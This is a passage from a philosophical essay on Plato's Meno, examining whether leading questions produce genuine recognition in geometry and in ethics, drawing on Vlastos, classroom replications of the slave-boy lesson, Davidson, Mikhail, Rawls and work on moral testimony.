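It is harder to judge whether he saw *why* each step holds. Vlastos thinks the boy is reasoning about squares and not just reading the answer off a picture. His evidence is that nobody objects that the two halves of a small square are unequal, as they visibly would have been if Socrates drew the figure by hand. That is plausible, but a boy who was taking Socrates' word would also have ignored the wobbly lines. Socrates also gets the boy to agree that the tilted figure has four equal sides, but a diamond can have four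 equal sides without being a square, and nobody checks that the corners are right angles. They are, because each corner consists of two half right angles, one from each of two neighbouring squares. Vlastos says the boy would have accepted at once that the angles are equal if Socrates had mentioned it. He probably would have, but the objection is that he agrees too readily with what Socrates says.

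The objection counts more against the claim that the boy *discovered* the diagonal, since Socrates supplied it, than against the claim that he *recognized* it as the answer. The boy could check it by counting half-squares, much as someone can check that 83 divides 8,051 without having found that factor herself. Who proposed the diagonal matters little for Meno's problem of recognition. It matters more that the boy checked it himself, though Socrates led him through that too.

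### "As if in a dream"

Socrates says that the boy still does not know the answer and has only true opinions, "awakened in him, as if in a dream" (85c). He adds that the boy must be questioned many times and in many ways before these opinions become knowledge. Vlastos points out that the scholar A. E. Taylor was therefore wrong to say that the boy began by not knowing something and ended by knowing it.

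So Socrates might accept part of the objection. He claims only that the boy has a correct belief and cannot yet give the reason for it. This is easier to defend than the claim that a few minutes of leading questions gave the boy knowledge. Vlastos remarks that someone can discover something without yet seeing why it must be so, and that the boy is in this position at the end of the lesson.

Marshall compares students who memorize arguments to a blindfolded person following directions, such as ten steps forward, then left, then eight more steps. She can reach the place, but if something blocks the path, she is stuck, because she does not know the ground on either side. The boy may be in a similar position. He can say "use the line from corner to corner", but he has no practice in working out what to do if the problem changes. Questions asked in many ways would give him that practice. Socrates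 could ask him to double a five-foot square, draw a square half the size of the first one, or explain to another slave why three feet was wrong.

None of this happens in the dialogue. Dimas observes that Socrates asserts the step from true belief to knowledge in about two lines, without demonstrating it or arguing for it. Dimas thinks Plato did not need to, because a true belief the boy has good reason to hold is already enough to answer Meno. That may be so, but it leaves the most interesting claim about teaching without support. Socrates' prediction also assumes the boy will want to continue, and Dillon finds no sign of this in the text. Socrates says the boy will be glad to look for the answer, but the boy never shows any curiosity. He looks to Dillon like a servant called away from one chore and given another.

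Nobody can now give Meno's slave a second problem, but experimenters can give one to other people who have had the same lesson.

### Repeating the lesson

In *From ancient Greece to modern education*, Goldin, Pezzatti and colleagues (2011) took adolescents and educated adults through a 50-question version of the dialogue. Most of the questions need only simple addition or multiplication. The participants behaved much like the boy, and even where many different mistakes were possible, the vast majority made the same one he did. Goldin and colleagues see this as evidence of intuitions that people share across centuries and cultures. It also suggests that Plato understood how people go wrong. But everyone in the study heard Socrates' misleading hints, which may have caused some of the mistakes.

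In a 2025 study described by the University of Cambridge, Nadav Marco and Andreas Stylianides gave the problem to ChatGPT-4, a model since superseded. The chatbot used algebra, did not make the boy's mistake when they tried to lead it there, and produced the diagonal only after they said they were disappointed not to get an "elegant and exact" answer. It could describe Plato's solution when they asked about it, so we can learn little from its performance about how someone who does not know the answer might recognize it.

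The more important result of the 2011 study came after the dialogue, when the experimenters showed participants a square of another size and asked them to double it. Almost half could not, although they had followed the whole argument and agreed to its conclusion a few minutes earlier. The last three questions of the dialogue had even repeated, in different ways, that a square drawn on the diagonal has twice the area of the original.

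In *Producing or reproducing reasoning* (2017), Goldin, Pedroncini and Sigman studied the lesson in a classroom, with 81 teenagers at two summer science camps in Patagonia, held a week apart. The 41 at one camp had a 40-minute lesson adapted from the *Meno*, with 23 of its questions. The 40 at the other did a quiet activity for about the same time. The pupils in the lesson wrote down their answers to each question. The teacher could not respond to each pupil, so she said things like "Many people think that the side should be 4". Like the boy, all of them got the side of the double square wrong the first two times she asked for it.

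Both camps then had nine problems, with up to three minutes for each. The first, which the taught pupils had just been through, was to draw a square with twice the area of a 2-by-2 square. Of the taught pupils included in the analysis, 57% solved it, while none of the controls did. To count as correct, an answer had to include some explanation, in words or a drawing, of why the new square was the right size.

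The other eight problems tested how far the learning transferred to new problems. Four of them could be solved with the diagonal. These included drawing a square with half the area of the original, drawing one with eight times the area, and doubling the area of a square pool with a tree at each corner without cutting down any trees. (The new pool is a tilted square with a tree at the middle of each side.) The remaining four were also about area but did not need the diagonal. Goldin and colleagues compared the controls with two groups of taught pupils, those who had solved the first problem and those who had not.

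| Pupils | Correct on diagonal problems | Correct on other area problems |
|---|---|---|
| Controls | 11% | 53% |
| Taught, failed the first problem | 17% | 56% |
| Taught, solved the first problem | 63% | 69% |

The pupils who had solved the first problem did far better than everyone else on problems that used the diagonal. On the other area problems, the differences between the three groups were not statistically significant. These pupils seem to have learned something about diagonals that went beyond doubling one square, but it did not make them much better at geometry as a whole. Teaching clearly helped on only one problem without a diagonal, which was to draw a square with four times the area, and the teacher had drawn that figure twice during the lesson. The groups did no differently on the triangle problem, which Goldin and colleagues had put among the diagonal ones. Half of the taught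 pupils who solved it used the area formula they had learned at school.

The pupils who failed the first problem did about as badly on the diagonal problems as pupils who had never had the lesson. Goldin and colleagues conclude that the lesson did nothing for them. This may be too strong, since a small benefit would be hard to detect in only about 14 pupils. Some of them went on to solve a later problem, such as halving the square or enlarging the pool. Goldin and colleagues suggest that the extra time may have helped them put together what they had heard. Or the later problems may have helped by asking about the diagonal in new ways, as Socrates said one should.

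Goldin and colleagues excluded nine of the 41 taught pupils because they could not answer the last question of the lesson, and it was unclear how much attention they had paid. If none of those nine could have solved the first problem, the success rate for the whole class falls from 57% to a little over 40%. Dividing the taught pupils by whether they solved the first problem also exaggerates what the lesson achieved, because those who solved it may have been better at this kind of geometry to begin with. A fairer comparison combines the two taught groups, which together solved roughly 43% of the diagonal problems, against 11% for the controls.

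Goldin and colleagues also assigned whole camps, not individual pupils, to the lesson or the quiet activity. One camp could have had better mathematicians, or more pupils who had met the problem at school, which would have affected the result. But this is unlikely to explain the difference between 57% and zero, especially as the taught pupils had all begun with wrong answers and the groups did not differ significantly on the problems without diagonals. A more serious limitation is that no third group was simply told the answer and the reason for it. The study therefore shows that many pupils learned more from a lesson made of leading questions than from no lesson, but not that they learned more than they would have from a clear explanation.

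Critics are right that agreement at the end of a lesson like the boy's is weak evidence of understanding. Of the 41 taught pupils, 32 (78%) answered the last question, and a teacher who stopped there, as Socrates did, would have passed them all. Only a little over half of those 32 could then double the square on their own. But critics who think that leading questions *prevent* understanding are wrong about the pupils who could do this. Their teacher led them to the diagonal just as Socrates led the boy, and they could explain why it worked and use it on new problems.

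If Meno's slave was like these teenagers, the chance that he understood the answer was only slightly better than even. His chance may well have been lower, since the teenagers had been to school and had chosen to spend part of their summer at a science camp. Goldin and colleagues recommend that teachers set one more problem right after the lesson to find out which pupils need more help. Socrates instead asks Meno whether the boy's answers were his own, which Meno could judge no better than a reader can.

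## Does recollection carry over from geometry to morality?

When Socrates introduces recollection in the *Meno*, he names virtue first among the things the soul can recollect. In Jowett's translation, the soul can call to mind all that it ever knew "about virtue, and about everything" (81c). But Socrates demonstrates recollection only with geometry, and nobody in the dialogue recollects what virtue is.

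Socrates clearly means the theory to cover more than geometry, since he says that the slave could do the same in every other branch of knowledge (85e). Ohkusa argues that Meno has also been recollecting all along. If the slave's wrong answers were part of recollecting, then Meno's failed definitions could be too. This fits what Socrates says. However, the slave's wrong answers look like progress only because we know where they led. If the lesson had stopped when he guessed three feet, we would have little reason to think he was recollecting anything, and Meno's search for a definition stops at about that point.

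### The method of hypothesis

Since Meno wants to know whether virtue is teachable before they have found out what it is, Socrates borrows a method from geometry (86e–87b). When someone asks a geometer whether a certain area will fit inside a certain circle as a triangle, he may reply that he cannot tell yet, but that it will fit if the area meets a certain condition and will not fit otherwise. Scholars disagree about what the condition is. The general idea is to replace a question you cannot answer with another that has the same answer and may be easier. Socrates applies it to virtue as follows (87b–89c):

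1. Knowledge is the only thing anyone can teach, so virtue is teachable if it is a kind of knowledge and not otherwise.
2. Virtue is good, so it always benefits people.
3. Health, strength, beauty and wealth benefit people who use them wisely and harm people who do not. Qualities of the soul are similar. Courage without sense is only a kind of confidence, and it can do harm.
4. So wisdom is what makes all these things beneficial.
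5. So virtue, which always benefits people, is wisdom, either wholly or in part.
6. So virtue is teachable.

This argument is the closest anyone in the *Meno* comes to recollecting something about virtue. It starts from a claim neither speaker doubts, that virtue is good, and reaches a conclusion Meno had not seen. If recollection is just seeing how truths are connected, as Vlastos proposed, the argument could be an example of it.

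But the fifth step is doubtful. A strong medicine may help patients only when a doctor chooses the dose, but that does not make the medicine a kind of medical knowledge. Socrates allows for something like this when he says "in part". But if wisdom is only a part of virtue, the rest might come from practice or from nature, which would leave Meno's original question open.

Socrates soon has doubts of his own. A sound principle, he says, should seem right later as well as now, and if virtue were teachable there would be people who teach it, but he finds none. Themistocles, the Athenian statesman, had his son Cleophantus taught to throw a javelin while standing on a horse, but nobody ever called Cleophantus as good or wise as his father. Pericles and other famous men did no better with their sons. The sophists say they teach virtue, but Meno cannot decide whether they do, and Gorgias, whom he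 admires, laughs at their promises. Socrates concludes that virtue has no teachers and no pupils, so it is not teachable, and so it is not knowledge (96c–d, 98e).

The lack of teachers of virtue is weak evidence that virtue cannot be taught. Nobody in Athens taught calculus, but people can learn it. The argument also fits badly with recollection. Socrates says at the start of it that it makes no difference whether he and Meno call something "teachable" or "recollectable" (87b–c), but the slave recollected geometry without ever having had a geometry teacher. He needed someone to ask him good questions, and a shortage of such people in Athens would not show that nobody can recollect virtue. Socrates does not make this point, though he ends by allowing that an exceptional statesman might be able to make a statesman of someone else (100a).

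### The equal, the just and the good

The *Phaedo* returns to recollection. Socrates' friend Cebes summarizes the proof from the *Meno*: people can give correct answers by themselves if someone questions them well, especially with a diagram (73a–b). Socrates then offers a different argument. When we look at two equal sticks, we notice that they fall short of perfect equality. To notice this, we must already know what equality itself is, and we have never seen it. So we must have learned it before we began to use our senses, which means before we were born. Socrates says the same argument applies to the good, the just and the pious (75c–d).

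Weiss (2000), in *The Phaedo's Rejection of the Meno's Theory of Recollection*, argues that Plato deliberately abandons the *Meno*'s version of the theory. Cebes, not Socrates, presents the old proof, and Socrates immediately offers another in case Simmias is not persuaded, though he has expressed no doubt. "Rejection" may be too strong, because people often add a second argument without withdrawing the first. But the two versions do differ, since the slave in the *Meno* recollects the solution to a problem, while the *Phaedo* is about a standard people use to judge things. Weiss also points out that the new version depends on the forms, whose existence the speakers never fully establish.

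The *Phaedo* does at least say how recollection might extend to morality. People can see that every actual city falls short of perfect justice, much as they can see that the sticks fall short of perfect equality. But if two people disagree about which stick is longer, they can lay one beside the other. Two critics of a law may agree that it falls short of justice while one wants it harsher and the other milder, and they have no comparable way to settle their disagreement. Socrates also says that anyone who knows these things must be able to explain them. Simmias replies that there may be nobody left who can by the same time tomorrow, when Socrates will be dead (76b).

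### Disputes that measuring can settle

In the *Euthyphro* (7b–d, Perseus translation), Socrates describes how moral disputes differ from mathematical ones. He asks Euthyphro what sort of disagreement makes people enemies. The two of them would settle a disagreement about which of two numbers is greater by arithmetic, one about size by measuring, and one about weight by weighing. He says the disputes that cause anger are about right and wrong, noble and disgraceful, and good and bad, because people cannot reach a satisfactory agreement about them.

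Socrates then says that nobody dares to argue that a wrongdoer should go unpunished, and that people instead dispute who did wrong, what he did and when (8b–e). The principle that wrongdoers should be punished does not identify any wrongdoers, so people with very different views can all accept it. Their agreement on it therefore does not show that they share the same moral principles and disagree only about the facts.

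Euthyphro is prosecuting his father for murder. One of Euthyphro's labourers killed a slave, and the father tied the labourer up, threw him in a ditch and sent to Athens for advice. The labourer died before the answer came. Euthyphro's relatives say that the father did not kill him, and that even if he had, nobody should trouble himself over a murderer (4d–e). A doctor might settle the first point, but the second would remain in dispute even after everyone had agreed on the cause of death.

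When Meno's slave had conflicting beliefs about the double square, logic did not determine which one was false, any more than it did for Charmides. But he could settle the question by looking at the drawing and counting four small squares where he had expected two. Anyone else who counted would also have got four, even someone who badly wanted the answer to be two. A moral equivalent would have to be a check that people can do for themselves and whose result does not depend on the view they are testing.

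In the *Protagoras* (356c–357b), Socrates describes an "art of measurement" for pleasures and pains. Pleasures, like objects, look larger when they are near, and people choose badly because they misjudge the size. Measuring would correct the mistake and, he says, save our lives. But even if someone could measure pleasure this accurately, the method would work only for people who already agree that pleasure is the good, because measuring how much of something there is cannot show whether it is what matters. In the *Gorgias*, Socrates argues against Callicles that pleasure is not the good.

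Clear cases are a better candidate. In Book 1 of the *Republic* (331c), Cephalus seems to think that justice is telling the truth and returning what one owes. Socrates asks about a friend who lends you weapons, goes mad and then wants them back. Everyone present agrees that returning them would be unjust. Their verdict does not depend on Cephalus's definition and even goes against it. In this respect it resembles the slave's count.

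Mistaken verdicts are easier to detect in geometry than in morality. Someone who miscounts squares will probably find the mistake by counting again or asking a neighbour to count. But if Meno thinks again about whether a slave may govern his master, he will get the same answer as before, and so will his neighbours. People have overturned this verdict and others that once seemed clear, but they did so through arguments and new experience, and no simple procedure would have shown those who disagreed that they were mistaken.

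A counterexample can refute a claim as decisively in ethics as in geometry, if the verdict on the case is right. A single case of justly keeping what you owe refutes the claim that justice always requires returning it. But counterexamples can only eliminate answers. In the geometry problem, checking the area ruled out the slave's first two answers and also confirmed that the diagonal was correct. No comparable check can confirm a definition of justice, even one that survives every counterexample anyone has thought of.

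Checking beliefs for consistency also helps, but it is even less like counting, because a person who finds a conflict still has to decide which belief to give up. Consistency alone would lead them to the truth only if the beliefs they started with were mostly right, or if the true ones were especially hard to give up.

### Is there enough truth in everyone?

Recollection would supply what Vlastos's thesis (A) requires. If every soul has learned the truth about virtue and still contains it, then anyone who is wrong about virtue always has something in him that conflicts with his mistake. Potter considers a version in which all true beliefs follow from a small number that nobody can get rid of. A man who gave up a true belief to save a false one could then always derive the true one again. This version fits Socrates' remark that all nature is akin.

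It is hard to call these truths "beliefs", because the slave had no opinion about diagonals before the lesson. If the truth about virtue is in people in the same way, their beliefs may be consistent until someone asks the right question. (A) is then true only if "belief" includes whatever they would come to accept under questioning. That makes (A) very hard to test, because when Callicles remains unconvinced, a defender of recollection can always say that he needs more questioning. Socrates also gives no independent evidence that the soul has learned about virtue, only that it has learned geometry.

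Davidson defended a similar claim without appealing to earlier lives. He thought Plato eventually regained confidence that the elenchus could reach truth through consistency. Gjesdal (2014), in *Davidson and Gadamer on Plato's Dialectical Ethics*, quotes Davidson's explanation that Plato relies on there being "enough truth in everyone" to give us hope of learning what the good life is. Silva Filho (2002), in *Davidson*, connects this with Davidson's theory of how people understand one another.

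The theory starts from the problem of interpreting someone whose language nobody has translated. Suppose a visitor hears her host use a word whenever it starts to rain. She guesses that it means "rain", but only because she assumes that he is usually right about the weather. If she assumed that he was wrong about nearly everything, she could not connect his words with anything, and so could not say what he believed. This shows only that she must find him mostly right by her own standards, and they might both be wrong. Davidson therefore adds that what a belief is about depends partly on what usually causes it. In the simplest cases, a belief that rain regularly causes is a belief about rain. If so, nobody can be wrong about most things.

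A false belief will then usually conflict with many true ones, and someone who wants to be consistent will usually do better to give up the false one. This supports a weaker form of (A), with "usually" in place of "always". It also implies that both speakers in a good conversation will have something to correct. Gjesdal reports Davidson's complaint that in the early dialogues only Socrates' partners turn out to have inconsistent opinions. In the *Philebus*, which Davidson admired, Socrates begins by defending wisdom against pleasure and ends by agreeing that neither makes a good life without the other.

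But two consistent people can still disagree. Suppose the man from the family feud, who believes that an injured man must take revenge, has a neighbour who thinks revenge is wrong. They agree about knives, brothers, death, the weather and thousands of other things, which is more than enough for them to understand each other. Each could make his beliefs consistent and still keep his view of revenge.

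Davidson extended his argument to values, with some reason. If a stranger used a word only to praise people for counting blades of grass, we would doubt that it meant "just". We could translate it as "just" only if he applied it to many of the same things we do. However, the feuding neighbours can meet this condition by agreeing about easy cases, such as that it is unjust to cheat a friend. So the argument gives us good reason to doubt that anyone is wrong about all of morality, but little help in deciding who is right about revenge.

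One could avoid the objection by saying that truth *is* consistency. *Socratic Elenchus and the Coherence Theory of Truth* argues that consistency is enough for truth only on a theory of this kind. The boldest form of the theory, as Davidson describes it, makes every belief in a consistent set true. But then the man and his neighbour are both right, although one says that revenge is a duty and the other says that it is wrong. This seems unacceptable. According to Silva Filho, Davidson came to think that coherence theories make truth depend too much on what people are able to find out.

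Davidson's later papers give the elenchus a different role, which is to clarify what people mean. Nakayachi (2026), in *The Significance of Dialogue*, takes him to hold that people form concepts mainly in dialogue. This role fits Charmides, who needed to work out whether by "quietness" he meant composure or slowness. Clarification would also remove disputes in which people use one word for two things. But the neighbours are angry because they already understand each other's view of revenge.

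### An inborn moral grammar

The linguist Noam Chomsky used the name "Plato's problem" for the question of how people can know so much given so little experience. He was thinking mainly of language. Young children produce sentences they have never heard and follow grammatical rules nobody has explained to them. Chomsky's answer is that children are born with some of the principles of language. Like Leibniz, he keeps Plato's idea that the knowledge comes from within but drops the claim that we acquired it in an earlier life.

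John Mikhail, a legal scholar, defended a similar view of morality in *Elements of Moral Cognition* (2011). Part of his evidence comes from people's reactions to invented cases. In one, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Most people say diverting it is permissible. In another, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a bridge into the trolley's path, and most people say this is wrong. They often cannot explain why they judge the two cases differently. Mikhail thinks they are unconsciously applying rules much like those of criminal law, which treat harming someone as a means differently from causing the same harm as a side effect. He also argues that children make some distinctions, such as those about what a person intended, that are too fine for them to have learned from what adults tell them.

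Meno's slave similarly had correct opinions but could not explain why they were correct. If Mikhail is right, questioning could help people to state rules that they already follow, much like recollection. Critics reply that adults constantly correct children's behaviour, far more than their grammar, so children may be able to learn these distinctions after all.

Even if moral rules are inborn, they may not be true. Most people who went through the geometry lesson in Goldin's experiments made the slave's first mistake, so an intuition can be both widespread and false. In geometry, people can discover the mistake by counting squares. If people were born with a mistaken moral rule, such as that strangers matter less than relatives, they would all find it obvious and have no comparable way to discover the mistake.

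Comparing morality with language makes the problem worse, because nothing outside English speakers makes English grammar correct, and nobody thinks French grammar is truer than English grammar. The closer the comparison, the less reason it gives us to think that moral judgements are about anything beyond the people who make them. A moral grammar could explain why people in different places agree about many cases, but it could not show that they are right.

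### Reflective equilibrium

The philosopher John Rawls suggested the comparison between morality and grammar in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), and Mikhail took it from him. Rawls's own method, which he called reflective equilibrium, goes beyond describing the judgements people already make. It begins with "considered judgements", such as that religious intolerance is unjust, which people make confidently and calmly, with nothing to gain from the answer. A person then looks for principles that would explain these judgements. Where a principle and a judgement conflict, she may revise either one, and she goes back and forth until they fit. In the wider form of the method, she also considers rival principles and the arguments for them.

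Rawls called moral philosophy Socratic because people may change their judgements once they see the principles behind them. His method improves on the elenchus by leaving open whether to reject the thesis or a premise, whereas Socrates usually assumes the thesis should be rejected. It also gives people some guidance in choosing. Charmides, for example, could ask himself which of his three beliefs he would still hold in a calm moment, away from an impressive older man, and which of them explains the most about temperance.

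Richard Brandt objected in 1979 that Rawls's method has no way to improve bad starting points. A person's confidence in a judgement does not show that it is credible, and fitting such judgements together may only rearrange her prejudices. Rawls excludes judgements that people make in fear or from self-interest, but he cannot exclude the effects of upbringing in the same way. The man with the feud may be calm, and revenge would only put him in danger, so neither exclusion would rule out his judgement.

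Norman Daniels replied that this demands too much too soon. People trusted their eyes long before anyone could explain how eyes work, and an explanation of why considered judgements are reliable may also have to come late. This is a fair answer to someone who wants proof before the inquiry starts. But people could already check their eyesight by reaching for things they saw or asking others what they saw, whereas the corresponding check for moral judgements is to compare them with other moral judgements.

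Reflective equilibrium can show that a person's moral views are coherent and have survived comparison with other views. To conclude that these views are true, she must also assume that her considered judgements were mostly right to begin with. Socrates could have justified this assumption by saying that the soul learned the truth before birth. Rawls has no such explanation, and in a 1975 paper he proposed setting aside the question of moral truth while philosophers studied the moral views that people hold.

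### If there are no independent moral truths

Everything so far has assumed that moral questions have correct answers that do not depend on what anyone thinks. Many philosophers have denied this. Wolfsdorf observes that in the 1930s, leading analytic philosophers held that moral statements were neither true nor false, which left them little reason to study Socrates. He quotes Bertrand Russell's claim in 1935 that calling something valuable gives expression to our emotions, "not to a fact" that would still hold if our feelings were different. J. L. Mackie argued in 1977 that moral statements do try to describe facts but that there are no such facts, which would make every claim Socrates and Polus make about what is shameful false. Part of his evidence was the kind of disagreement Socrates describes to Euthyphro. Mackie thought that people's ways of life explain it better than the idea that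 some of them see moral facts and others do not.

Disagreement alone does not prove that there are no moral facts. People also disagree about how life began, and there is a fact about that. Mackie's argument depends on the further claim that moral disputes would continue even if everyone knew the relevant facts and reasoned well. Euthyphro's dispute with his relatives suggests that some would, but nobody has been able to test this for moral disputes in general.

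If Mackie is right, nobody has ever recognized that an act is wrong, because there are no moral facts to recognize. On Russell's view, there is likewise nothing for a moral judgement to get right. Questioning could still usefully show the man with the feud that the person he hates did not kill his brother, or that he wants two things he cannot have together. He would then recognize a fact about the killing or about himself. He might also feel that he had seen the truth about revenge, but on these views that feeling would be a mistake or simply a change in his attitudes.

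Constructivism is a view between Russell's and Socrates'. Constructivists hold that there are moral truths, and that they are true because people would accept them after the right kind of reflection. Rawls defended a version of this view about justice in 1980. If constructivism is right, people can still recognize moral truths in a fairly strong sense. A woman can be wrong about what she would accept on reflection, just as she can be wrong about whether she would enjoy living abroad, and she can find out by reflecting. Coherence would also matter more, since reaching it might be part of what makes a moral claim true instead of only evidence for it.

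In the Perseus text, Socrates asks Euthyphro whether the gods love the holy because it is holy, or whether it is holy because they love it (10a). A constructivist must similarly say whether people would reject cruelty on reflection because it is wrong, or whether it is wrong because they would reject it. If it is wrong because they would reject it, then it would not be wrong for people who reflected just as carefully and approved of it. If they would reject it because it is wrong, then it was wrong before they reflected, and Meno's question of how they could recognize this arises again.

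The German philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer's reading of Plato makes recognition less dependent on this dispute. Gjesdal explains that Gadamer thought Socrates wants people to give an account of the good they already live by. Gadamer wrote that everyone must be able to answer because the question "asks him about himself". Someone questioned in this way may recognize, perhaps with a shock, what he has been living for, whether or not moral facts exist. But the man with the feud could also recognize that he has been living for revenge.

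## How can recognizing a moral truth be told from going along with the questioner?

Even if there are moral truths to recognize, a person who says "yes" to Socrates may not have recognized one. In the *Republic* (from *The Complete Plato*), Plato has his brother Adeimantus make this complaint (487b–c). He says that nobody can answer Socrates' arguments, but that Socrates' listeners feel each question leads them slightly astray, because they are less practised at asking and answering. The small slips add up until the listeners find that they have overturned everything they used to think. They run out of replies without being convinced, as weak draughts players run out of moves when a stronger player shuts them in.

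These listeners need not be stubborn or confused. Suppose an argument depends on ten premises and a listener is 95% sure of each. If the premises are independent, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60%, and with twenty it falls to about 36%. So she can sincerely accept every step and still reasonably hesitate at the end. If she also has good reason to think the conclusion is false, she may rightly suspect a mistake she cannot find.

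Callicles is a different case, because he often does not accept the steps either. In Plato's *Gorgias* he says that pleasure and the good are the same, explaining that he does not want to contradict what he said before (495a). Socrates protests that Callicles is no use as a partner if he speaks against his own convictions. Callicles insists that he means it, and Socrates refutes him at length. Callicles then says that of course some pleasures are better than others, and that Socrates seizes on anything people concede, even in jest (499b). Soon he agrees only to finish the argument and please Gorgias (501c), and then he refuses to go on (505c–d). Socrates continues alone, starting from the point that the pleasant and the good differ, "as Callicles and I agreed" (506c).

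Later Callicles rejoins the conversation and gives what may be his most candid answer. He says that Socrates seems right, though he cannot tell how, and that he does not quite believe him (513c). Socrates blames this on Callicles' love of the Athenian people, whose favour he needs for a political career. Socrates may be right, since people do resist good arguments when accepting them would mean giving something up. But Callicles' words also fit the possibility that, like Adeimantus's listeners, he senses a bad step in the argument but cannot point to it.

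### Socrates' replies

One of Socrates' two replies to complaints of this kind is that people may take back their answers. When Polus objects that Gorgias made an admission only out of shame, Socrates offers to withdraw anything that Polus thinks they wrongly admitted (461d). Later, when he is answering his own questions, he asks the others to stop him if he grants himself something untrue (506a).

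This is a fair offer to someone who knows which answer was wrong. It helps Adeimantus's listeners much less because, like weak players who cannot tell which move lost them the game, they do not know which answer to take back. Socrates also makes his offer to Polus on the condition that Polus keep his answers short. He does not want to sit through speeches, but a person who feels that a question is misleading may need a long answer to explain why.

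The other reply appeals to the "say what you believe" rule. If Callicles had obeyed it, his answers would at least have been his own. But Socrates does not enforce it, and says he will have to make the best of whatever Callicles gives him (499c). When Callicles asks whether Socrates wants him to agree, Socrates says yes, if he thinks it is true. Callicles answers "be it so", and Socrates moves on (516c–d). The rule would not help Adeimantus's listeners either, because they believe each answer when they give it.

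### Tying a belief down

Near the end of the *Meno* (97a–98a), Plato explains what a merely correct answer lacks. Socrates compares a man who knows the road to Larissa, a city in Thessaly, with one who has never been there but has a correct opinion about the way. Both will get their companions there. Meno suggests that the man with knowledge will always succeed, while the man with only a correct opinion will succeed sometimes. Socrates replies that the second man cannot go wrong as long as his opinion is right.

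Meno then wonders why anyone values knowledge more than true opinion. Plato has Socrates answer by comparing true opinions to the statues of Daedalus, a legendary sculptor whose figures were so lifelike that they ran away unless their owners fastened them. Socrates says that true opinions are also fine while they stay, but they soon leave unless someone ties them down by working out the reason, which he calls recollection. Suppose a stranger at a fork in the road insists that Larissa is to the left. A guide who has only a correct opinion may give in, while one who knows how the roads run has a reason to disagree.

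On this account, if a person agrees with a true moral claim because of how someone put the questions, the next skilful speaker can change his mind, though he may act as well as someone who sees why the claim is true. Tying a belief down produces knowledge only if the belief is true and the reason given for it is what makes it true. The man with the family feud has held his belief in revenge for years and can give a reason for it, but that does not make it knowledge.

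### The midwife

Socrates describes his part in other people's discoveries differently in Plato's *Theaetetus* (translated by Fowler, 1921). Theaetetus, a gifted young mathematician, cannot say what knowledge is and cannot stop worrying about it. Socrates tells him that this worry is a labour pain (148e), and says that he practises his mother's art of midwifery on men's minds. Just as midwives are past the age of bearing children, he is barren of wisdom, so his companions learn nothing from him and make their discoveries within themselves. He does claim skill in testing whether a young man's mind has produced something real or only an image (150b–c), which ordinary midwives never have to do because women bear only real children.

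In the *Theaetetus*, Socrates describes himself as a midwife to other people's ideas. As in the *Meno*, the ideas come from the learner and not from Socrates, but Burnyeat (2012), in *Explorations in Ancient and Modern Philosophy*, finds that Socrates promises much less as a midwife than he does in the theory of recollection. In the *Meno*, every soul contains true opinions that the right questions can bring out, whereas the midwife finds that some young men are not pregnant with ideas at all and sends them to other teachers. He never mentions earlier lives or assures Theaetetus that the answer is in him. All of Theaetetus's definitions of knowledge fail, leaving him with a better idea of what he does not know.

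Socrates' comparison of himself to a midwife is more helpful than his theory of recollection for judging what someone's assent is worth. After the geometry lesson, he asked Meno only whether the slave's opinions were his own. A midwife of ideas must also ask whether the idea is any good, since a person's own idea can be worthless.

It can be hard to tell whether an idea belongs to the person answering or the person asking. Theaetetus proposes in a single sentence that knowledge is perception (151e). Before testing this, Socrates spends about nine pages developing it with theories from the philosophers Protagoras and Heraclitus. Partway through, Theaetetus admits that he cannot tell whether he accepts these theories, or whether Socrates does (157c). Burnyeat sees this process as a way of finding out what Theaetetus really thinks, because in philosophy nobody knows his own opinion until he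 has thought through what it commits him to. This is often true, but Theaetetus might also have formed a new opinion while following Socrates through other people's theories.

### Accepting a moral claim and understanding it

Recent philosophers have approached the same difficulty by asking what is wrong with taking someone's word on a moral question. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, considers a person who wonders whether she may eat meat, asks a friend, and believes the answer without hearing any reasons. Most people would rely on a friend in this way about whether animals can suffer, but many find it odd to do so about whether eating them is wrong. Socrates says that he only asks questions, but a leading question can reveal what the questioner thinks. If Charmides agrees that temperance is always fine because Socrates evidently expects him to, he is taking Socrates' word for it.

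Hills's explanation is that a person who relies on someone's word may gain knowledge but usually lacks *moral understanding*, a grasp of why the claim is true. A person who understands can follow someone else's explanation, give one in her own words, draw the moral conclusion from the facts that support it, and supply the reason when given the conclusion. She can also do the last two in similar cases. These abilities usually require practice, as riding a bicycle does, and nobody can pass them on just by stating the answer.

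Hills thinks it is sometimes right to rely on other people. She takes an example from the philosopher Karen Jones about Peter, who sincerely opposes sexism but is bad at noticing it except in blatant cases. When women he knew called certain men sexist and he could not see why, he should have believed them. Guided agreement can similarly leave someone better off, with a true belief he could not have reached alone, although he still has no way to judge the next case.

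Sliwa (2017), in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, argues that moral understanding is simply having enough knowledge, rather than a separate achievement. Hills gives the example of Eleanor, who believes her friend Mary when Mary says that eating meat is wrong because modern farming is cruel, but who cannot say what follows about fish or well-treated animals. Hills concludes that Eleanor knows why eating meat is wrong without understanding why. Sliwa replies that Eleanor just knows less than Mary, who has found out how farmers keep and kill animals. On either view, Eleanor's agreement with Mary does not show how much she has grasped, and her answers about fish would show more.

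Sliwa's other objection matters more here. She describes Julie, who is kind and honest and reliably sees what to do, but can say little more to explain it than that it is the right thing. Julie still seems to understand morality well. When a friend asks how to handle a quarrelsome relative, Julie asks questions that draw attention to things the friend had overlooked, without explaining or recommending anything, and the friend then sees what to do. If this is possible, questions can lead to recognition even when the questioner could not have stated the reason.

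People can also recognize a moral truth without any argument. Sliwa quotes George Orwell's account of walking behind a condemned man in Burma and seeing him step aside to avoid a puddle. Orwell wrote that until then he had never realized what it means to kill a healthy, conscious man. *Being Wronged and Understanding Moral Wrongness* (2025) defends a related claim about victims, that the experience of being wronged gives a person a distinctive understanding of why such treatment is wrong. A test that only asks for explanations will miss some of this recognition.

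### Five tests

Plato's worries and Hills's list of abilities suggest five ways to find out whether someone who has said "yes" has recognized anything:

1. Ask her to give the reason in her own words.
2. Ask her to apply it to a new case.
3. Put an objection to her.
4. Have someone else question her later.
5. Consider whether the same technique could have won her assent to the opposite.

Suppose that Ruth promised her friend Tom that after his death she would burn his diaries without reading them. Tom has died, Ruth is curious, and nobody else knows about the promise. A questioner gets her to agree to the following:

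- Breaking the promise would be wrong if Tom were alive, even if he never found out.
- The only relevant difference his death makes is that he certainly will not find out.
- So breaking the promise is still wrong.

Ruth says "yes" to all three. The second statement is the doubtful one, because Tom's death may also mean that there is no longer anyone for her to owe.

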